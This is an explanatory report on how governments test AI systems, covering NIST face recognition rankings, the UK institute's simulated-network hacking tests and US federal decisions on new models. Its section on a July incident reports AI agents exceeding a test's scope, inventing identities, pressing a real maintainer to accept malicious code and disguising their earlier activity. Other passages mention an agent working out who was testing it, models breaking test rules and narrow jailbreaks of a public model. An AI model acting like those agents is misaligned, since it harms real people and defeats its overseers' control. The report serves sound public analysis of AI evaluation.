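A little-known company can reach the top of NIST's rankings. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* described the debut of TrueSight Laboratories in September 2026. The American company apparently had no website at the time, although in 2019 NIST had asked entrants for a "non-trivial web presence". Its first one-to-many algorithm came second with databases of 640,000 and 1.6 million people but did less well with larger ones. In one-to-one matching of mugshots, TrueSight shared first place with QazSmartVision.AI and two established vendors, Paravision and Innovatrics.

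New companies also continue to enter. The one-to-one updates of October and November 2026 included 25 returning developers and 13 first-time ones, two of them universities, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. The 2010 test had ten participants, the 2014 report covered 16, and the 2018 report covered 45. By October 2026, NIST's one-to-one table listed 451 developers, according to the vendor Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026). These counts come from different kinds of test, so they give only a rough idea of the growth. Neural networks and rising demand would also have attracted new companies without NIST's help.

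Buyers seem to pay attention to the tests, but it is harder to show that a good rank wins business. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* describes participation as expected, or explicitly required, for many contracts. An executive at the vendor TECH5 said that customers consult NIST's fingerprint tests when choosing large identity systems (Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*). The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* says that important US government programmes use the most accurate technologies. But TECH5 and the association's members benefit from such claims. There is no well-documented case of a small vendor winning a particular contract because of its rank, or of a law that relies on the rankings.

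A company can also do well without a high rank. Entrust bought the identity-checking company Onfido for more than $400 million in 2024. An Onfido algorithm submitted in 2025 ranked 289th at matching visa photographs to border photographs, and the algorithm's successor ranked 178th in January 2026 (Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026)). Entrust evidently valued Onfido more for something else, such as its customers or the rest of its product. Even so, Entrust's director of engineering said the company was aiming for the top 100 and then the top ten.

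The tests probably help unknown vendors get considered by buyers, who can compare them with established companies at no cost. How often this leads to a sale is unknown.

NIST closed its one-to-many test on 30 October 2026 and planned to reopen it on 30 November with new photographs and an explicit accuracy requirement. A new entrant must first have a one-to-one algorithm that misses no more than 2.5% of true matches between visa and border photographs when set to allow one false match per million comparisons. About three in ten of the one-to-one algorithms with a result on that test would fail, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026). The requirement probably keeps out few serious competitors, even small ones. The median developer in NIST's table misses 0.78% of true matches, and TrueSight's first algorithm missed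 0.14%.

### What a rank does not tell a buyer

Rank depends heavily on the kind of photograph. The Idemia algorithm that came first on frontal mugshots was 26th when searching with photographs taken from the side. In October 2026, the best developer missed 0.20% of matches on mugshots and the median developer missed 0.44%. For pairs of border photographs, which are often badly lit, the figures were 0.28% and 4.70%. Small differences in rank may also mean little, since ten one-to-one algorithms had error rates within 0.01 percentage points of each other on mugshots in September 2026.

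Vendors can make almost any result sound impressive. Youverse announced that its first one-to-many algorithm had found the right person 99.57% of the time, and called this a "powerful validation" (Biometric Update's *Youverse highlights population-scale facial recognition accuracy in NIST evaluation*). Its miss rate of 0.43% was about twice that of the Panasonic algorithm that ranked ninth a few weeks later.

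The software in the test may also differ from the software on sale, because NIST accepts prototypes. It doesn't test the cameras, the staff or the rest of a finished system. Accuracy also falls as photographs get older. Microsoft's 2018 algorithm missed 0.32% of people two years after they were first photographed and 1.6% after 18 years, while a competitor's miss rate rose from 2.12% to 15.4%. A police force with old photographs could therefore get much worse results than those in the main ranking.

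The tests did not cover some uses. In 2022 the vendor Oosto argued that they revealed little about live video surveillance, where people do not pose and cameras may be at extreme angles. FaceTec objected that NIST used only flat images and so could not assess three-dimensional systems such as Apple's Face ID (Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs*). Both companies had products that the tests did not suit, but their objections were reasonable. In 2024 NIST addressed part of Oosto's objection with a separate video test that included crowds and cameras more than 300 metres away.

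Vendors can still tune their software to the test to some extent, even though NIST keeps the photographs secret. A vendor can submit a version, see its score, keep the changes that helped and try again. NIST allows one submission every four months, partly to slow this down. But Paravision is on its 23rd submission, and each score gives a developer some information about the hidden photographs. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a vendor's improvement is real. The new one-to-many photographs should make this easier, because software that has merely adapted to the old ones will probably fall behind other software.

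For these reasons, Grother and colleagues advise anyone running a face recognition system to measure its accuracy on their own photographs. The public ranking is more useful for making a shortlist.

### Secret tests for other AI models

In July 2026 NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which extends testing on secret data to other kinds of AI. The programme is voluntary and begins with vision language models, which take both images and text as input, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Organisations can contribute either data or a model, and testing is to proceed in four phases, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026). NIST provides common data and scoring, so developers can compare their results, as they can in the face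 recognition tests.

DualChem, Scale AI's October 2026 chemistry benchmark, contains 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a substance. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. According to FedScoop, Scale's researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

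Tests of general-purpose models can use secret data, a common procedure and published results, as NIST's face recognition tests do. NIST could also limit how often developers submit new versions. Other features of the face recognition tests are harder to copy.

Face recognition has clear right answers, because two photographs either show the same person or don't. Smith notes that, according to NIST's draft guidance, benchmarks work best for tasks like this, which are structured, verifiable and stable over time. With open-ended chemistry questions, someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and it is less clear what a high score means. A model that does well on DualChem may be more useful to both honest chemists and poisoners, so a regulator can't tell from an accuracy ranking which model is safest.

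Face photographs are also plentiful, since governments collect them in the course of other work. In 2018 NIST ran about 154,000 searches for people known to be in its database. At a miss rate of 0.45%, that many searches gives a margin of error of roughly 0.03 percentage points if the searches are independent, compared with about four points for DualChem. If DualChem's questions leaked, experts would have to write new ones.

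Leaks are harder to prevent with general-purpose models. A face recognition program runs on NIST's own computers with no connection to the vendor. The most capable AI models usually run on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send secret questions to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the tester has to trust the developer to comply. A government can run an open-weight model itself if it has enough computing power. But in early 2026, NIST was looking for outside companies to host such models for the American centre, and wanted them not to keep the data from its tests (Hansen, in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*).

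A face recognition algorithm also needs no elicitation, meaning work to draw out its abilities, because it receives photographs and returns scores. To rank chatbots fairly, NIST would have to use the same elicitation for all of them, and might then miss what a more determined user could get a model to do.

Perhaps the most important difference is what developers gain from a high score. A high score helps face recognition vendors sell their software, so NIST can rely on volunteers. AITE should also be able to rely on them for its tests of useful abilities. But a high score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon may bring restrictions. A small developer might still enter to show that its model is safe, but the developers that a regulator most needs to test have the least reason to volunteer.

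## The UK institute's hacking tests of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI test how well their models could hack with safeguards against hacking switched off, despite the risk that a high score would bring restrictions. In April, the best model broke into a small, weakly defended simulated network in three out of ten attempts. On 1 December, AISI reported that two newer models had broken into a much better defended one in every run they completed.

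### From puzzles to simulated networks

When AISI began testing hacking ability in 2023, it asked models questions in a chat window. It then moved to "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each puzzle tests a single skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) points out that the puzzles are also unrealistic and take little account of a defender's monitoring.

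A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI's experts arrange the range's machines, services and weaknesses so that an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. The model starts with access to the network and works on its own.

In The Last Ones, the attacker tries to take data from a protected internal database on a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

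AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve the whole range. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so it would probably have scored higher with more tokens.

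The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial control systems. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

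In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table adds exact 95% intervals for the success rates.

| Reported | Model | Range | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
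| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

AISI took the newer version's results as a sign that ability can jump without the release of a new model. The Cooling Tower result supports this, since no model had solved that test before. The improvement on The Last Ones is weaker evidence. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least this much 18% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples.

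AISI's measurements on other hacking tasks also showed faster progress. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By May 2026 AISI said it was doubling "every few months", and recent models were ahead of its earlier trends.

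### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. The protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated security software. To solve the range, a model has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

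The designers of The Last Ones planted a route for the attacker to find. They planted none in Zero Energy because they wanted to know whether a model could find its own, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

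AISI gave three OpenAI models the objective and no hints. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it.

| Model | Solved | Median time per run | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50, but its median run took nearly three times as long. Some news reports made the model look faster than it usually was, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, which gives the fastest time as the model's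 time.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April. Scores on The Last Ones and Zero Energy are not directly comparable, so results on Zero Energy alone are better evidence of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every Zero Energy run, while GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, solved it in every run it finished.

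AISI also reported behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The Astra models formed ideas about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. This may well be a new ability, though a model has less need for original research on a range with a planted route.

### What 12 successes in 12 runs establishes

The formula for the standard error of a score fails here. With every run a success, it gives √(1 × 0 / 12), or zero, as if 12 runs had removed all doubt. An exact calculation starts from the chance of a perfect record. If the model's true success rate is p and the runs are independent, that chance is p¹². A 95% interval leaves 2.5% for each end, so its lower limit is the rate at which a perfect record would happen 2.5% of the time:

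p¹² = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.735

The interval therefore runs from about 73.5% to 100%. A model that failed one time in ten would still have a 28% chance of 12 successes in a row, so AISI has not shown that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. For GPT-6 Astra, 11 out of 11 gives a lower limit of 71.5%. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would make the interval 62% to 99.8%. The tests don't show which Astra model succeeds more often, but both are almost certainly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this network. A model with a success rate of 73.5% would have less than a 2% chance of failing even three times in a row.

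The exact success rate within the interval would matter little to an attacker who could try again. At a rate of 73.5%, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 93% of the time, and the two together would typically cost less than $350. In a real company, though, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders.

These results apply to one network, Zero Energy. In NIST's terms, the runs measure benchmark accuracy and not generalized accuracy, which here is the share of similar networks that the model could break into. If the model could always break into half of those networks and never into the others, it would still have a 50% chance of scoring 12 out of 12, depending on which kind AISI built. Even if Zero Energy were a random draw from all such networks, one success would give an exact interval of 2.5% to 100% for the share the model could break into.

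Another 12 successes would raise the lower limit for Zero Energy to about 86% and would cost roughly $2,000 at list prices. But only a second network would reduce this uncertainty, and building one might take AISI another five months.

### How far Zero Energy resembles a real network

AISI listed many differences between its test and a real attack, and they do not all point in the same direction.

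| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | Easier than with the public version |
| Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to alarms | Easier |
| A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details | Easier |
| A Windows security feature was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully protected network |
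| The network was small and had no cloud services | Unclear |
| The network had no real users and no neglected old systems | Probably harder |
| The models had no internet access and no human help | Harder |

AISI had wanted the models to start outside the company's internal network, but because of the router fault they began in what it called a position of "assumed compromise". The results therefore show what the models can do once partly inside the network, not whether they can get in. Neither AISI nor the NCSC caught the mistake when reviewing the range. Real networks contain such mistakes too, but AISI can't say how the models would have done without this one. It plans to fix the fault and test separate starting positions inside and outside the network.

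The absence of defenders probably matters even more, because a median run lasted 15 hours or longer, which would give a competent security team time to notice and react. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show whether it could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

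AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' abilities, because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve their performance. But the findings do not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, some of which have people watching for intruders.

### The July incident

The Astra models had no internet access partly because AISI had become much more cautious since the summer. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents the institute was testing acted against real people and organisations.

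AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) went out of scope, compared with one of Sol's 35. The five other models stayed within scope. These rates are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort.

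In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities, used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and, when someone objected, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but it conceded that they had sometimes come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being vigilant.

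On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to the most capable models and ended every run within an hour of the alert. By then, agents had been acting outside the test for up to three days.

AISI named several causes:

- The agents pursued their goal persistently and kept looking for new routes to it.
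- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.
- The agents had open internet access, and nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, because AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary.

The faulty prompts only partly explain this behaviour, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered this soon enough.

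Outside experts disagreed about how much the incident revealed about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasised the role of the people who had set up the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation firm Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised. Hobbhahn argued that developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this but still haven't managed to.

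Part of the disagreement is about what the agents believed was real. AISI could not establish when they understood that they were acting outside a simulation. If an agent mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its actions would be less worrying as evidence of deception, but the maintainer would have been in just as much danger.

Almost nobody defended the lack of live monitoring. Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought it should have been monitored live from the start. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, said "You just don't test without monitoring" and saw the same failing in recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

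AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, what had happened and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also announced plans for an independent review by METR and a search of AISI's past evaluations for similar behaviour. For future tests, it promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that a model can solve each task by the intended route. Staff would also have to justify internet access each time.

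By 28 September, AISI had built a test based on the incident. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 1 October, the institute published an update on the security changes it had made and those it still had to make. When AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy, it kept them offline and monitored them separately so that they stayed within the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

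### Realistic tests and the risks they create

A realistic test gives the model good tools, internet access and weak or no safeguards, roughly as a criminal would. If the model then strays outside the test, it can use the same tools and access against real people, with little or nothing to restrain it.

Cutting off the internet is the simplest protection, but it may lead AISI to underestimate a model that would otherwise look things up or download tools. AISI had allowed access in July so that models could download tools. Losing access may matter less for the newest models, since the Astra models built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. Filtered access would be more realistic, but staff would have to foresee which sites an agent could misuse.

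AISI could also tell agents to leave real people alone. This takes almost no effort and seems worth doing, but it relies on the model obeying, and the institute's cheating study had already found models breaking the rules of a test. Live monitoring preserves more of the realism, but it has to work throughout a run that may last 40 hours and block a harmful action before the agent completes it.

The more a fictional company looks like a real one, the harder it is for an agent to tell where the exercise ends. But if the simulation is crude, the agent may recognise the test and behave differently. In April 2026, AISI described an agent in a sealed test environment that, despite precautions, had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there.

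These problems don't justify giving up the tests, because criminals will try the same models without any precautions, and AISI learned about the behaviour while it could still warn the developers. But an institute that tests dangerous abilities has to meet the standards of a laboratory that handles dangerous materials, which AISI failed to do in July.

### What followed from the measurements

The hacking tests have most clearly affected advice to defenders. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The agency wants them to fix weaknesses in internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, monitor those systems continuously, and take offline any old ones they can't maintain.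 Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Haigh expected open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027.

That judgement combines AISI's test result with the NCSC's own knowledge of how badly many companies protect themselves. This knowledge can partly make up for the fact that AISI tested only one network. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new. The measurements gave organisations a reason to follow it sooner, though nobody has shown how many did.

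Ministers have used AISI's work in a similar way. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government said AISI gave it an "independently verified, robust assessment of current capabilities". The letter asked company boards to take responsibility for cyber security and use existing government schemes, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Informing policy was part of AISI's purpose from the start, as the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out.

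The institute's influence on particular decisions is harder to trace, because ministers hear much of its advice in private. On 30 November, the day before AISI published the Zero Energy results, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to seek a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI's findings may have contributed, but Burnham had other reasons for concern. An AI-assisted attack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and some of its services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

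Developers have made some changes after government tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two institutes with improvements to the company's safeguards and products. Its most detailed example comes from the American centre, which found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. In December 2025, Computer Weekly reported that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes a few model generations earlier. They still succeeded with every system they tested. The developers had their own reasons to strengthen these protections, so AISI can claim only part of the credit.

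Developers can repair a faulty safeguard more easily than they can remove a model's ability to hack, because that ability is closely related to the programming skill customers pay for. After a result like Zero Energy, the practical choices are to strengthen the safeguards, restrict who can use the model or delay its release. AISI can recommend these measures but can't require them.

AISI is therefore an adviser with unusually good evidence, and its influence depends on whether others act on that evidence. The NCSC can turn test results into instructions that companies can follow, and ministers can propose laws. Companies may respond to fix a problem or to avoid bad publicity. There was little time for any of this before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already placed the model in its own "critical" category for cyber risk, and released it with safeguards in mid-November, within days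 of AISI's tests. The public learned the results about two weeks later.

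## The US centre's role in federal decisions on new models

The US centre has no more legal power than AISI, and in 2026 it had much less influence on its own government. It lost a director in April and had to stop publishing its assessments in June. That month, officials elsewhere in the government shut down Anthropic's best models and delayed one of OpenAI's.

### What five companies agreed to

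OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary agreements with the centre since the Biden administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that NIST receives each company's major new models before and after public release under these agreements. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. The new agreements cover evaluations before release and research into what frontier models can do and how to secure them (Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*).

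Experts from other agencies can join an evaluation through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so a specialist with a security clearance could test a model on material that the developer's own staff may not see.

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, concentrating on national security risks, but outsiders know little about most of them. The centre has published some results, including a comparison of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones, but the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting. OpenAI itself described the two flaws the centre had found in ChatGPT Agent.

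### A director removed after four days

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some officials attributed the removal to that dispute, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

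The May announcement of the three new agreements soon disappeared from the web. White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they finished an executive order, the Journal reported. Removing the announcement did not necessarily end the agreements, and the centre was still testing frontier models in July.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 gives the main work to the Treasury, the defence department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber agency, CISA). They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. The order never mentions the centre, and section 3 names NIST once, as one of the bodies that the three departments consult.

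| Task | Who carries it out | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified hacking benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | NSA director | Not among the officials named for consultation |
| Decide whether a model exceeds the threshold | "The Federal Government", probably the NSA director | Not specified |
| Choose the trusted partners who get early access | Developers and the government together | Not specified |

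The wording is not entirely clear about who applies the threshold. The NSA director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. A later clause provides only that developers can ask "the Federal Government" whether a model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists interprets the director's role as including both tasks, which seems the most natural reading of the whole section.

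The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before its limited release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A developer could offer only two days. The limited release may come weeks before the public one. Even 30 days is only long enough to run existing tests. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range in four days, but building the range had taken five months.

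The order gives the government no power to delay a model that scores alarmingly high on the benchmark, because section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit. That disclaimer applies only to section 3, so it does not stop officials from demanding a licence under another law. A developer cannot sue under the order over a designation it thinks is mistaken, because section 5 rules out any legally enforceable rights.

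The Congressional Research Service says that important developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who pays for the benchmark.

### The halt to published assessments

Shortly after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Journal's sources described a struggle over authority. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security, and other officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

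OpenAI sided with the centre and asked for it to get more resources and responsibilities. A company might well prefer a civilian tester it has worked with for years to an intelligence agency that could slow its releases. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could hold back innovation.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has filters that block help with hacking. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

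A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). According to Quartz, Anthropic said the US government, AISI and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful requests.

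Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon's chief executive told officials about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

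These findings are consistent, because a model with no known universal jailbreak can still have narrow ones. Officials had to decide how serious a narrow jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a product, without an agreed scale of severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one only afterwards. More testing by the centre could have shown how much the method helped an attacker, but it could not have set the threshold for withdrawal.

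The government's reasons are also uncertain. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing export control laws (The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Both reports may be fair, since Lutnick could name a risk the law covers without giving evidence that these models posed it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

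Lutnick based the directive partly on a 2018 law on emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had apparently never used in this way. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

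On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the filter blocks Amazon's method over 99% of the time, but acknowledges that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government that it would expand early access to future models and report malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

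According to Anthropic, the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, its judgement gives little support to the shutdown, since the old safeguards were the ones that had alarmed officials. But the centre was not allowed to publish its assessments, so the public has only the company's account, which does not include how the centre tested the safeguards.

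OpenAI avoided a similar order by cooperating in advance. It showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do and, at the government's request, released the model first to a small group of partners. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework.

Lutnick wrote on social media that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). An official might describe a licensing system that way, but the order had disclaimed one four weeks earlier. Hoefer worries that a series of such decisions can become a rule in practice without anyone drafting it or asking for public comment. The government never published the letter, so other developers could learn little from this case about what to avoid.

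### The framework finished in August

A White House official said in early August that the voluntary framework had met its 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report relayed in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. They had apparently not seen the final details before a briefing on 4 August (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Semafor noted that companies not at the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

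The White House would not disclose the criteria for a covered model or the method of assessing one, and planned to share them only with developers and researchers who needed them. Constantin reported that it also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review by 10 September, so the scheme seems to have been operating by then, but the standards and results remained confidential (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

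In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. The original explanation was that agencies were still carrying out the order. That became less convincing once the framework was complete, but in November the Associated Press described the halt as still in force. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None comes from NIST or the Commerce Department. In November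 two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not name. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

### Who measures and who decides

The centre carried out tests in June 2026 but did not make the decisions about the models. The Commerce Department formally imposed the export controls, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Seven officials reportedly took part in the first discussions, none of them from the centre. Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. The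 centre's tests of the new safeguards may have made that easier, but nobody has shown that they changed the outcome.

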